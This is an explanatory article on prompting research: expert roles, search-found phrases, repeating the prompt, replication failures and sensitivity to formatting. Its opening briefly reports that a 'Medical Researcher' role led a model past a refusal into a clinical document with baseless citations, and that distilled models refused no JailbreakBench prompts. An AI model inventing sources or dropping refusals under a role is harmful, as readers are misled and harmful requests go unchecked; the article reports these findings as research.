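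Assigning a role can change whether a model answers at all. In one of Ji and colleagues' cases, a model refused a medical request but produced a detailed clinical document when the same request assigned it the role of "Medical Researcher". The score for depth rose from 1 to 5, but the score for avoiding unsupported details fell from 5 to 2.6 because the document included citations and institutional details that had no basis.

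Roles can also make a model more likely to refuse harmful requests. Hu and colleagues gave models the role of a safety monitor and tested them on JailbreakBench, a set of prompts designed to extract harmful content. The share of attacks the models refused rose from 53.2% to 70.9%.

### Does a role change what a model knows?

A role can't add facts because it doesn't alter the model's parameters, but it can change which facts the model brings up, how it presents them and whether it replies. This fits most of the findings above. In one of Ji and colleagues' examples, a user wanted code to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in patients with brain and spinal cord injuries. Without a role, the model described a generic prediction program. With the words "as a data scientist" added, the same model used information it must already have had, warning that giving a lot of fluid, a standard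 treatment for sepsis, can be dangerous after a brain injury.

The account also explains why telling the model it is an expert hardly changes its accuracy on multiple-choice questions. These questions already specify what to recall, and a more detailed answer doesn't earn a higher score.

The gains from experts chosen for each question are harder to explain, because they appeared in scores for correctness. These roles may contain a hint about the relevant topic. Gemma 2 27B generated a suitable specialist from each question, for example in "properties of the ceiling function", which could help a much smaller model identify the topic. That should help smaller models most, but larger models gained more, perhaps because they are better at using the hint. Comparing "You are an expert in Minoan civilization" with "This question is about Minoan civilization" would show whether the role itself contributes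 anything.

Roles that imply ignorance are a different kind of exception. The largest Llama and Gemma models often did worse when told to act as less educated people, and their scores followed the stated level of education on 51% to 88% of tasks, so the role clearly changed more than style. The models still had the knowledge, since they could answer without the role. Apparently a role can make a model perform below its actual knowledge but can't add to that knowledge. Users who ask a model to be a child or a beginner to get a simple explanation may therefore get a less accurate one. They can avoid this risk by asking for an explanation that a beginner could follow, which describes the reader rather than the model.

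Some models improve when given a role for reasons unrelated to expertise. Hu and colleagues tested two models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output. Nearly any role raised their scores in reasoning, coding and science, and the matching expert had little or no advantage over the others. The researchers think any long opening triggers the reasoning habits these models learned in training. The same two models refused none of the harmful requests, with or without the safety role, probably because their later training had erased the habit of refusing, so the role had no habit to strengthen.

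For open-ended work, the main alternative to a role is to describe the reply directly. Instead of "You are an experienced cardiologist", a user could ask which causes of chest pain are most urgent, what would distinguish them and when to call an ambulance. Anthropic suggested this approach in November 2025, and it leaves less for the model to infer. But none of these studies compared a role with a careful description of the same reply, so they don't show how much depth a role would add to a request that already asks for depth.

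## Odd phrases found by search, and repeating the question

People guessed that offering tips, being polite and assigning expert roles would improve a model's answers. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind instead had a model propose phrases and kept the ones that scored best. This produced "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", and a similar search the following year produced a prompt in the style of Star Trek. Asking the question twice also looks odd, but the way models process text gives a reason to expect it to work.

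### How a model searches for a better phrase

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, used one model to write phrases and another to try them out. On GSM8K, the school maths problems, the search went like this:

1. The second model answers about 260 training problems with a plain opening phrase, such as "Let's solve the problem", and a program calculates its score.
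2. The first model receives a prompt with the best phrases so far (up to 20) and their scores, three sample problems, and a request for a new phrase that scores as high as possible.
3. It answers this request eight times, at a temperature high enough to give varied phrases.
4. The second model tries each new phrase on the same training problems. The phrases and scores join the list, and the process returns to step 2, for up to 200 rounds.

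Neither model's parameters change. The first model is shown which wordings did well and writes more like them. In one run, the score rose from 60.5% to 71.3% with "Let's break it down!" in round 4 and to 78.2% with "Let's do the math!" in round 6. The "deep breath" phrase appeared in round 107. The scores were essential, because when the researchers asked for 50 phrases at once without them, none did better than "Let's solve the problem."

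### "Take a deep breath"

Yang and colleagues then tested the phrases on GSM8K's 1,319 separate test problems. Some of the results for PaLM 2-L, a large Google model:

| Phrase | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step. | 80.2 |
| Break this down. | 79.9 |
| Let's do the math! | 76.3 |
| Let's think step by step. | 71.8 |
| Let's solve the problem. | 60.8 |
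| Let's work together to solve this problem step by step. | 49.4 |
| (no phrase) | 34.0 |

With this model, the "deep breath" phrase found by the search beat "Let's think step by step" by 8.4 points, or about 111 problems, which is too many to put down to luck. It also did better on two other sets of maths problems, scoring 95.3% against 85.7% on MultiArith and 54.3% against 44.9% on AQuA.

The mention of breathing may not have helped at all. "Break this down" came within four problems of the winning prompt without it. A proper test would compare the full sentence with "Work on this problem step-by-step" alone. A friendly sentence that also asks for steps scored 49.4%, which shows how erratically this model reacted to wording.

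Most users also apply the phrase differently, by putting it in a request to an instruction-tuned chatbot. The researchers put it at the start of the answer from this PaLM 2-L, which had only been pretrained, so the model continued as if it had already written those words.

The researchers tested one instruction-tuned model, Google's text-bison, and the search found different top phrases for it. The best, "Let's work through this problem step-by-step:", scored 68.5%, compared with 64.4% for "Let's think step by step" and 56.8% with no phrase. The model that had generated the "deep breath" phrase this time generated four conversational sentences about solving word problems together, which also scored 64.4%. *Revisiting Prompt Engineering* (2025) tested the "deep breath" phrase on personalised recommendations and found no improvement.

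Instructions found by search beat "Let's think step by step" by more than 5 points on 19 of 23 harder tasks with PaLM 2-L and on 15 with text-bison. Some of these instructions explain how to do the task. For questions about when someone could have visited a place, the best instruction for text-bison was to list the times when the person's whereabouts were unknown and rule out those when the place was closed. The model scored 80.4% with this instruction and 53.6% with a vaguer one to find the "optimal time slot". A user could write an instruction like the more detailed one without any search.

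The winner's curse applies here too: scores on the questions used for searching were often 5 to 20 points higher than on new ones.

### Positive thinking and Star Trek

Battle and Gollapudi (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts*, compared handwritten encouragement with automatic search. They combined five openings (such as "You are highly intelligent."), three task descriptions and four endings (such as "This will be fun!") into 60 system prompts, one of which was empty. Three models answered up to 100 GSM8K problems with each. These are the results on 100 problems when the models also reasoned step by step:

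| Model | Empty system prompt (% right) | Mean of all 60 | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 35 | 40.3 | 35 | 44 |
| Llama 2 13B | 47 | 45.4 | 41 | 49 |
| Llama 2 70B | 63 | 66.2 | 62 | 70 |

With step-by-step reasoning, encouragement seemed to help two models and slightly hurt the third. Without it, no combination beat the empty prompt on Llama 2 70B. Battle and Gollapudi conclude that "the only real trend may be no trend".

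One of the endings was "Take a deep breath and think carefully." The paper lists the score of every combination, so it is possible to average Llama 2 70B's results by ending, with 15 combinations for each:

| Ending | Mean accuracy on 100 problems (%) |
|---|---|
| I really need your help! | 67.1 |
| (none) | 66.5 |
| Take a deep breath and think carefully. | 65.8 |
| This will be fun! | 65.3 |

The whole range is less than two problems out of 100, and the deep breath did slightly worse than no ending at all.

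In the automatic search, each model used the toolkit DSPy to write and score its own prompts. Using 50 problems, Llama 2 70B produced a system prompt that asked a starship's command to "plot a course through this turbulence" and made each answer start with "Captain's Log, Stardate". Battle and Gollapudi wrote that the model's mathematical reasoning could apparently be improved "by the expression of an affinity for Star Trek".

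With the Star Trek prompt, the model scored 66% on the 50 problems used to find the prompt but 52% on a second set of 50. On the second set, it scored 60% with an empty system prompt and 56% with the worst of the 60 handwritten prompts. The four-problem gap between the Star Trek prompt and the empty one could easily be chance, so the Star Trek prompt may not have done harm, but there is no sign that it helped on new problems.

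Battle and Gollapudi favour automatic search because they average the two sets of problems. On that average, the Star Trek prompt scored 59% and the best handwritten prompt 56%. The handwritten prompt did much worse on the problems used in the search (44%), so the Star Trek prompt may have suited those problems, but that wouldn't make it a good prompt for arithmetic in general.

The other winners make it even less likely that the Star Trek wording made the prompt work. When the search for the same model used 100 problems, the winning prompt said that the life of a president's advisor was at stake. With 25 problems, the winner asked the model to picture the problem in its mind's eye. Llama 2 13B's winner on ten problems falsely claimed that 2x + 3 = 7 gives x = 4, and the model still got five out of ten right on both sets. Such a search shows that a prompt worked well with one model on a few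 questions, but not which of its words mattered, if any.

### Using a found prompt on another model

*p1* (2026) lists later search methods, such as TextGrad and GEPA, which improve prompts using feedback written in ordinary language. But a prompt found for one model may still not suit another.

*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) moved prompts for chess puzzles between models. Accuracy rose in 31 of 49 pairings, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy rose from 14.49% to 17.59% with a prompt found for a weaker model. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), moving a prompt to a new model lowered accuracy by an average of 1.4% on questions about whether one statement follows from another.

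A prompt optimised for one model can severely reduce another's performance. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) searched for prompts for correcting grammar. The prompt found for Gemini slightly improved Claude's score, from 57.56 to 58.36, but reduced the score of Qwen3-8B, a small model, from 50.74 to 23.64. A prompt found for Qwen3-8B raised its score to 52.28. Someone who copies an optimised prompt from the internet therefore needs to test it on their own model, especially if that model is much smaller than the one the prompt was optimised for.

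### Why asking twice might help

A language model represents each token in a prompt as a long list of numbers, which each layer updates. In the usual design, a step called attention adds information to each token's representation only from earlier tokens. If a prompt gives 50 names and then asks for the 25th, the representations of the names can't contain any information from the question, because it comes after them.

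If the user pastes the whole prompt in twice, every name in the second copy comes after the first copy of the question. The model can then represent each of those names with the question and the full list available, and it can use these representations when it answers.

*Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling* (2026) works out how far this goes. With $k$ copies, each copy can draw on itself and on every earlier copy, which gives $k(k+1)/2$ pairings. In $k(k-1)/2$ of them, a copy draws on a complete earlier one, so their share is

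$$\frac{k(k-1)/2}{k(k+1)/2}=\frac{k-1}{k+1}$$

The share is zero for one copy, a third for two and a half for three. The paper found that copies beyond the second still helped when a model had to label every word, although earlier studies of tasks with a single answer had found no such gain.

Repeating the prompt takes more computation. According to *PARTREP* (2026), which proposes repeating only the most important tokens, a full second copy quadruples the computation in the attention step. The user may not notice a delay, because the model can process the tokens of a prompt in parallel, unlike those of a reply.

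### What happened when researchers repeated the question

Xu, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Re-Reading Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave the question, then "Read the question again:" and the question once more. They tested this with and without "Let's think step by step". The plain prompt didn't forbid reasoning. Some results:

| Model and benchmark | Plain, once (% right) | Plain, twice (% right) | With steps, once (% right) | With steps, twice (% right) |
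|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003, GSM8K | 19.48 | 24.79 | 58.98 | 61.64 |
| text-davinci-003, MultiArith | 31.33 | 42.33 | 89.33 | 93.33 |
| ChatGPT, GSM8K | 77.79 | 79.45 | 78.77 | 80.59 |
| ChatGPT, AQuA | 63.78 | 59.45 | 55.51 | 59.45 |

Across 14 sets of questions, re-reading raised text-davinci-003's score in 27 of 28 comparisons. It raised ChatGPT's score in 13 of 14 comparisons with step-by-step reasoning, but in only 7 of 14 with the plain prompt. Xu and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT had seen some of these problems with worked solutions during training, and that extra instructions disrupted what it had learned.

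The added sentence, "Read the question again:", may account for part of the gain. On GSM8K with step-by-step reasoning, giving ChatGPT the question twice raised its score by 0.6 points, while adding the sentence raised it by 1.8. Repeating the question more than two or three times lowered accuracy, possibly because the model started repeating it too. *Prompt Engineering Techniques for Language Model Reasoning Lack Replicability* retested re-reading and several other techniques on seven models and found that their reported benefits generally did not replicate.

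Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, dropped the added sentence and repeated the entire prompt. In February and March 2025 they tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3:

| Instruction to the model | Tests | Significantly better with repetition | Significantly worse | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
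| Don't reason | 70 | 47 | 0 | 23 |
| Think step by step | 28 | 5 | 1 | 22 |

The researchers counted a difference as significant if its p-value was below 0.1, which is looser than the usual 0.05. If repetition did nothing, about 7 of the 70 tests would still be significant, some in each direction, so 47 wins and no losses is clearly not chance.

Fourteen of the 70 tests used two tasks that Leviathan and colleagues designed to show the method at its best. One was the list of 50 names, where repetition raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 21.33% to 97.33%. Even if repetition won all 14, it still won at least 33 of the 56 tests on standard benchmarks.

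Two further results support the proposed mechanism. Repetition helped more when a multiple-choice prompt listed the options before the question, so that the model first processed them without access to the question. Padding the prompt with full stops to the length of the repeated version didn't help.

Most of the benefit of repeating the question disappeared when models reasoned step by step. Leviathan and colleagues note that written reasoning often starts by restating the question, which already gives the model a second copy. *Echoes as Anchors* (2026) studies the same habit in reasoning models, which restate parts of the prompt without being told to. The large gains therefore have the same limitation as the old results for "Let's think step by step", because both come from models that had to answer immediately, and current chatbots seldom do.

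*Replay Before You Reply* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found that repeating only the text helped less when models could reason first than when they had to answer directly. Results also vary between models. In *mmPISA-bench* (2026), a test in 43 languages, repetition helped a GPT model with reasoning switched off but not Claude Haiku. In recommendation tasks, *Revisiting Prompt Engineering* found that re-reading helped Llama 3.3 70B and hurt GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini.

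Repeating a prompt that includes a picture may help even when the model reasons before answering, perhaps because a model can restate a question in its reasoning but can't reproduce a picture there. When Zhang and colleagues repeated both the image and the question, average accuracy over 12 benchmarks rose from 70.9% to 72.6% for GPT-5.4 mini, from 84.1% to 85.2% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 68.3% to 69.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The gains were about as large when models could reason as when they answered directly.

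For some models, even a blank image between two copies of the question improved reasoning. The image adds no information, so part of the gain seems to come from the extra tokens, which give the model more places to store intermediate results. The full stops in the earlier test produced no such gain, and it isn't clear why.

### What to repeat

Repeating only part of the prompt has weaker support. *Asking Again and Again* (2024) repeated just the question three or five times and found almost no change for GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek V3. Llama 3.1 gained a few points, mainly when it had to answer from memory. Putting the question both before and after a passage, which should let the model use the question while processing the passage, didn't reliably help either.

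*Instruction Duplication as an Inference-Time Control Primitive* (2026) tested giving models the same instructions twice. The share of replies that passed all eight format checks rose from 90.22% to 93.17%, but the models got 3,793 of 6,300 answers right with or without the repetition. Repeating the instructions may therefore be worthwhile when a program has to read the reply.

Press advice can blur the difference between repeating the whole prompt and repeating only the instruction. La Nación's *Un truco mínimo puede mejorar las respuestas de la inteligencia artificial* ("A minimal trick can improve artificial intelligence's answers") suggests writing "Summarise this text in five lines" twice. Leviathan and colleagues would have repeated the text as well. If the text comes first and only the instruction is repeated, the model still processes the whole text before either copy of the instruction.

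## Why an effect appears in one model and not in another

Re-reading helped some models and hurt others, and the results for offering tips, politeness and expert roles were just as uneven. Comparing separate studies rarely reveals why, because they differ in models, questions and marking at once. In *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024) avoided part of this problem by testing several popular beliefs with the same questions and marking.

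### Several beliefs, one set of questions

Researchers took 150 questions from each of five reasoning benchmarks and checked all 750 by hand. In June 2024 they gave the questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3. Besides the familiar phrases, they tried adding a short biography of the user, because Perez and colleagues had suggested in 2022 that models give worse answers to people who seem poorly educated. One invented user was a molecular biologist from Stanford, and another had left school after third grade.

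| Addition to the prompt | Average change in accuracy, all models | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step" | 0% | 0.80 |
| Expert role | +1% | 0.21 |
| Emotional sentence | +1% | 0.74 |
| Highly educated user | −1% | 0.20 |
| Poorly educated user | −1% | 0.27 |

Re-reading was the exception, significantly improving both Llama 3 models. These results remained significant after Holm's correction for all 36 combinations of model and technique. None of the other four models improved significantly, including GPT-3.5, for which the original re-reading study had reported gains.

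Vaugrante and colleagues blame the failed replications on flawed questions, small samples, selective reporting and changes in the models. In CommonsenseQA, 10.9% of questions had punctuation problems, and other benchmarks had questions with missing information or wrong answers. EmotionPrompt illustrates selective reporting, since averaging all eleven of its additions instead of picking the best gives a relative gain of only 2.58%. Small samples are a less convincing explanation, because most of the 45 tasks in the EmotionPrompt study had 100 test cases.

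Their own test was also too small to exclude modest effects. On CommonsenseQA, asking for steps raised Llama 3 70B's accuracy by 8.67 points, but the gain wasn't statistically significant. The published statistics match a test that compares only the totals, which loses the sensitivity of a paired design. If a model gets 80% of 750 questions right, a gain must be nearly 6 points for such a test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. They also ran everything at temperature zero, so they couldn't average over repeated runs.

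The study therefore gives good evidence that these phrases brought no large general gain in the models of mid-2024. It gives little evidence about gains of two or three points, and none about later models. It also does not explain why Llama 3 differed from the rest. Four explanations could account for such differences, and more than one may be right.

### Meaningless changes move scores too

Even formatting, which has no tone, can affect a model's score. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the spacing, punctuation, capitals and numbering in prompts that included solved examples. On one task, replacing the colons after "passage" and "answer" with spaces raised a Llama 2 model's accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. The widest gap between two equivalent formats was nearly 88 points, with the largest Llama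 2 model.

The typical gap was much smaller, with a median of 7.5 points between the best and worst of ten random formats per task. If scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of ten are about 3.1 standard deviations apart on average, so the standard deviation was around 2.4 points. Two formats picked at random would then differ by about 2.7 points on average, which is as much as the gain claimed for many prompting tricks.

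The formats that worked well for one model often didn't work well for another. Sclar and colleagues also found that small format changes didn't lead steadily from worse scores to better ones. When they made two small changes in a row, the score rose twice or fell twice in about a third of cases, as it would if the scores were in random order. An improvement from one small edit is therefore no reason to expect further improvement from another edit of the same kind.

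Researchers still disagree about how sensitive newer models are. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied only the character that separates the solved examples in a prompt. Across 30 characters, the gap between the best and worst MMLU scores was 18 to 29 points in three small open models. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with its best separator, "@", and 33.0% with its worst, "?". Its average was 69.3%, so most separators lowered its score far less than the question mark did.

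*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of models' apparent sensitivity to prompt wording comes from how their answers are marked. The researchers tried 12 prompt templates on seven models. With a conventional automatic marking method, Gemma 2, a small Google model, scored from 25% to 90% on a set of science questions called ARC-Challenge, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The standard deviation fell to 0.5 points when another model judged whether each reply matched the right answer. Human markers largely agreed with that model's judgments.

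Current models still react to format, though. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested eight models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. They added personas and emotional phrases to the questions, and in other tests put five meaningless characters at each end of the text. These are some of the changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Model | Persona | Emotional phrase | Quotation marks | Spaces | Line breaks |
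|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.0 | −0.6 | −1.9 | +1.5 | +1.0 |
| GPT-5 | −4.0 | −4.1 | −0.8 | +0.8 | −0.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | −0.4 | −0.8 | −4.6 | −5.4 | −2.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.0 | −1.4 | −6.7 | −3.2 | +0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −14.8 | −2.5 | −21.6 | −3.6 | −3.3 |

Blank spaces changed Claude's score more than the emotional phrase did, so the phrase's effect need not have anything to do with motivation. GPT-5 seems to react badly to most changes in the prompt, not just emotional ones. It lost 3.7 points when the researchers put spaces around punctuation marks and about 5 points when they paraphrased the question. Every change they tried, apart from padding at the ends, lowered its score by at least 3.5 points.

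Errors in automatic marking probably inflate some of the larger losses. Llama 3.1 8B scored 21.9% with quotation marks and 10.7% with solved examples added. Guessing would get roughly a quarter right, so the marking program must have found no readable answer in many of the replies. Hua and colleagues describe this problem, which may explain part of the disagreement. It can't easily explain GPT-5's losses, since that model handled padding well.

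If sensitivity to format fully explained these effects, a popular phrase would do no better than arbitrary changes, and it would help or hurt different models unpredictably. A phrase that beat dozens of arbitrary changes in model after model would refute that explanation. No polite or emotional phrase has come close to doing so, but "Let's think step by step" did in 2022, when every wording that prompted the model to show its working beat every wording that didn't.

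### Training may have absorbed the useful tricks

A trick can't add much when a model already does what the trick asks for. The clearest case is step-by-step reasoning, which current models mostly produce by default. GPT-4o already did so in the 2024 replication. Asking it for steps increased its average reply from 531 to 931 characters but hardly changed its accuracy.

Training can also make a model less sensitive to wording in general. For *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026), Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues wrote ten versions of an instruction to label a text's sentiment as positive or negative. The pretrained version of Llama 3.1 8B averaged 72.7% across the ten, with a standard deviation of 21.3 points. The instruction-tuned version averaged 91.3%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. *LANTERN* (2026) also found that tuned models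 handled altered inputs better than pretrained ones.

But the tuned model needed a clear request. When Pecher and colleagues gave it minimal prompts, such as the text followed by "Sentiment:", it averaged 14.2% because it often wrote something other than a label. Some tricks may have worked in older tests because they gave the model its first hint of what the tester wanted.

Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, tried to remove models' sensitivity to wording through training. They trained four small models on 48 datasets, with several wordings for each, and tested them on kinds of task left out of the training. The training raised Llama 3.2 1B's score with the worst wording from 0.21 to 0.36, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures overlap with the correct answer. But across the models and methods, the gap between the best and worst wordings was still 40 to 57% of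 performance.

One obstacle was that different wordings of a task required conflicting adjustments to 57 to 64% of the model's parameters. Sadrieh and Štefánik got the most reliable gains for the worst wordings by using only one wording in each training step. Their largest models had 8 billion parameters. Companies train much larger ones on far more varied requests, so the remaining gap may well be smaller in commercial chatbots.

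If training teaches models to do by default what a trick used to prompt, a phrase should help a pretrained model most, its instruction-tuned version less and a reasoning model least. But insults affected Llama 2 more after tuning, which counts against this explanation and suggests that training can create sensitivity to a phrase as well as remove it.

Absorption does not easily explain the Llama 3 result either, because all six models in that test had been through instruction tuning. Perhaps the other four were more likely to restate the question without being told to. Counting the restatements in their replies would be an easy way to check.

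### Extra text can distract

Most prompting tricks add text unrelated to the question, which may make a model answer it less well. Consistent with this, Romanou and colleagues found that in prompts without solved examples, the persona and the emotional phrase each lowered the average score of all eight models. If the additions had only reshuffled right and wrong answers at random, about half of these 16 scores should have risen.

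The results were more mixed when the prompt included solved examples. The persona then helped in four of 12 comparisons, all with Qwen models. The examples may have made the task clear enough for those models to ignore the persona, but it hurt the two Llama 3.1 models even more than it did without examples.

Distraction could explain why a sentence is harmless in one model and harmful in another, since some models are better at ignoring irrelevant text. A model's size only roughly predicts how well it does this. With the persona, Llama 3.1 8B dropped 14.8 points, Llama 3.1 70B dropped 5.3 and the newer Llama 3.3 70B dropped only 1.0, but GPT-5 dropped 4.0.

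The amount of added text can't be the only factor, because a single question mark changed GPT-4o's performance. Distraction can't explain a gain. It also wouldn't explain a particular loss if an equally long irrelevant sentence did no harm, but Joshi and colleagues' control for praise and threats suggested that irrelevant text does harm performance.

### Opposite effects on different questions

A phrase may also help on some questions and hurt on others, leaving the average almost unchanged. GPT-4o's results on individual questions differed greatly between "please" and "I order you", but these differences mostly cancelled out in the average.

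Hua and colleagues found a similar pattern with neutral wording. Human markers checked answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks, with all 12 templates. On 73% of the questions, changing the template never changed whether the model was right. The share was only 52% on the hard science questions of GPQA Diamond.

On ARC-Challenge the share was 86%, which means that 14% of the questions changed for Gemma 2. Yet this is the same model whose overall score had a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The two figures fit together easily. Suppose that 140 of 1,000 questions hang in the balance, and that each template in effect tosses a coin for each of them. The number of right answers will then have a standard deviation of

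$$\sqrt{140\times 0.25}\approx 5.9$$

or about 0.6 percentage points. Individual answers change constantly and the total stays almost still.

Romanou and colleagues measured how much of this happens. Let $p_i$ be the share of prompt versions with which a model gets question $i$ right. If $\bar p$ is the average of these shares, the total variance of right and wrong answers splits into two parts:

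$$\bar p(1-\bar p)=\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(p_i)}_{\text{between questions}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{mean}\big(p_i(1-p_i)\big)}_{\text{within questions}}$$

The second part would be zero if wording never mattered. It made up roughly half of the total in most of the open models and more than a quarter in Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. These shares are upper limits, because the researchers ran each version only once and can't separate the effect of wording from chance. Their versions also included typos and deleted words, which do more harm than a polite phrase does.

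If a phrase corrects about as many answers as it spoils, that would explain why it seems to help one model but not another. Each model has its own borderline questions, so the phrase may correct slightly more answers than it spoils in one model and do the opposite in the next. Small tests would exaggerate the difference because they contain few borderline questions.

Repeating the runs can show whether a phrase's effects on single questions are real. A phrase that really helps with question 12 and hurts with question 30 should do so again in a fresh set of runs. The largest effects in the "please" result, which is based on 100 runs, pass this test.

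It is harder to show that courtesy causes these effects. Several polite sentences would have to improve answers to the same questions, and equally long sentences without courtesy would have to leave those answers unchanged. If one polite sentence's results don't predict another's, the effect comes from the particular wording, and calling it an effect of politeness is misleading. The same doubt applies to the program that learned to choose an emotion for each question.

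### A placebo for prompts

Drug trials give some patients a pill without the active ingredient. The equivalent for prompts is irrelevant text of the same length, in the same position. A tester studying politeness could compare "Thank you so much for helping me with this question" with "The library on the corner closes at six on Fridays". The baseline has neither. Some invented results, as percentages of right answers, would read as follows:

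| Baseline | Irrelevant sentences | Polite sentences | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | 82 | Courtesy helps |
| 80 | 82 | 82 | Any added sentence helps |
| 80 | 78 | 78 | Any added sentence distracts |
| 80 | 78 | 80 | Courtesy helps just enough to offset the distraction |

Without the placebo, the last row would look like no effect at all and the second would look like a success for politeness.

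A single placebo sentence isn't enough, because it has quirks of its own. Suppose that equally neutral sentences produce scores with a standard deviation of $\sigma_w$ points. If courtesy makes no difference, the gap between the average of $m$ polite sentences and the average of $n$ irrelevant ones will still have a standard deviation of

$$\sigma_w\sqrt{\frac1m+\frac1n}$$

If $\sigma_w$, the standard deviation of scores across sentences of the same kind, is 1 point, the gap between one polite sentence and one irrelevant sentence has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The polite sentence would then have to score about 2.8 points higher before the gap was much evidence about courtesy in general. With ten sentences of each kind, an average gap of about 0.9 points would be enough. Adding questions doesn't reduce this uncertainty, because it comes from the choice of sentences.

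The remark about the library has a weakness too. People often write "thank you" in prompts but seldom mention library hours, so the remark's oddness might distract a model more than its length does. A second, more fitting placebo, such as "The question that needs an answer is on the next line", would help to separate the effect of oddness from that of length.

### Published advice on newer models

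Çelebi and Penczynski (2026) included such a placebo when they tested common prompting advice on models from early 2026. Their PLOS One study, *Much Ado about Prompting*, was about annotation, in which researchers sort texts into categories. Much of the published advice for this work dates from the time of GPT-2 and GPT-3, when prompts were a sentence or two long.

The texts were messages that people had written while playing games in economics experiments. One task was to decide whether a message contained a promise. The other two were to judge how many steps ahead a player was thinking, one in a voting game and the other in a set of coordination games. An answer counted as right if it matched a label that two human annotators had agreed on. The tests used GPT 5.4, its smaller version GPT 5.4-nano and two Qwen 3.5 models, with about 703,000 requests in total.

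What the prompt explained mattered a great deal, at least in the harder tasks. These are GPT 5.4's results with a one-line definition of the categories and with the full instructions written for the human annotators:

| Prompt | Promises (% right) | Voting game (% right) | Coordination games (% right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 73.2 | 47.4 | 49.6 |
| One line and solved examples | 89.8 | 84.8 | 70.0 |
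| Full instructions | 74.2 | 81.3 | 81.0 |
| Full instructions and solved examples | 88.2 | 84.0 | 81.7 |

Changing how the prompt was presented made very little difference once the model had the full instructions. Çelebi and Penczynski compared headings and bullet points, which guides often recommend, with four plainer layouts. Only two of 48 comparisons were significant, one in each direction. Assigning an expert role on its own, such as a behavioural economist, made no significant difference to any of the four models.

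Adding a sentence that named the kind of experiment helped GPT 5.4 by 2.9 points on promises and 3.6 points on the coordination games. This supports the suspicion that assigning a role sometimes helps because the role mentions the topic.

The test lengthened the instructions by 50 to 275%, using either an expanded explanation of the categories or a placebo of irrelevant text of the same length. Neither addition significantly changed GPT 5.4's accuracy. Both affected the smaller models, but these effects mostly disappeared when the prompt included solved examples. The results are consistent with the idea that extra text distracts small models, but suggest that distraction plays little role in GPT 5.4, at least with instructions this detailed.

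Presentation mattered more with the one-line prompt. A quarter of the layout comparisons were significant, eight in favour of the plainer layout and four against it. Half of the 36 comparisons that added a role, a task description or both were significant, with 11 gains and 7 losses. Turning on reasoning did not reliably make up for missing instructions. It raised GPT 5.4's accuracy by 19.7 points on the coordination games but lowered it by 11.5 points on the voting game. With full instructions, reasoning made no significant difference on any task.

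Çelebi and Penczynski conclude that sensitivity to wording mostly reflects vague prompts or small models. The Brittlebench results are a reason for caution about this conclusion, because multiple-choice questions are already quite specific and GPT-5 still scored about 4 points lower when given a persona. But GPT-5 is an earlier model and was tested with its reasoning set to the minimum, so both findings may be right.

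The annotation study could also have missed small effects because it counted a result as significant only if the p-value was below 0.001. If a change of wording altered one label in ten, a gain on the promise task would have to reach about 2.7 points to be significant. The detailed instructions and the narrow vocabulary of the games also made the work easier than sorting tweets or interviews would be.

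Of the advice the study tested, defining the categories and giving solved examples carried over best to the newer models. Both give the model information about the task, which assigning a role or using bullet points mostly doesn't. A user who types a single line is closer to the study's one-line condition, where presentation can still improve or worsen the result, but nobody can predict which.

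## What heavy use can and cannot teach

Ordinary use of a chatbot seldom includes the comparison between wordings that makes a test informative, and having more conversations doesn't add it. Advice on wording from someone who works with a chatbot all day may therefore be less reliable than it seems, even if that person has read tens of thousands of replies, far more than many published tests contain.

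### The retry trap

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 60% of runs, and a user gets a wrong answer. The user adds a phrase that has no effect and asks again in a new conversation. The new answer still has a 60% chance of being right, so a user who does this after ten wrong answers will see the phrase "work" about six times.

A retry without the phrase would also have succeeded about six times in ten, but that comparison is missing. Without it, even a harmful phrase can look good. A phrase that lowered the model's success rate to 50% would still appear to fix half of the failures.

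Real questions differ in difficulty, which weakens the trap but doesn't remove it. If $p$ is the chance of a right answer to a question, the share of failures that a plain retry fixes is

$$\frac{\operatorname{mean}\big(p(1-p)\big)}{\operatorname{mean}(1-p)}$$

If half of a user's questions have a 90% chance of a right answer and the other half have a 30% chance, the average is still 60%. Most failures then come from the harder half, and a plain retry fixes 37.5% of all failures, so a useless phrase added to the retry would still seem to work more than a third of the time.

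Many users retry in the same conversation, which adds another problem because the model can read its earlier answer and the user's complaint. On a question with four options, the complaint alone rules out one of them, so any phrase sent with it can get credit for an improvement that the complaint caused.

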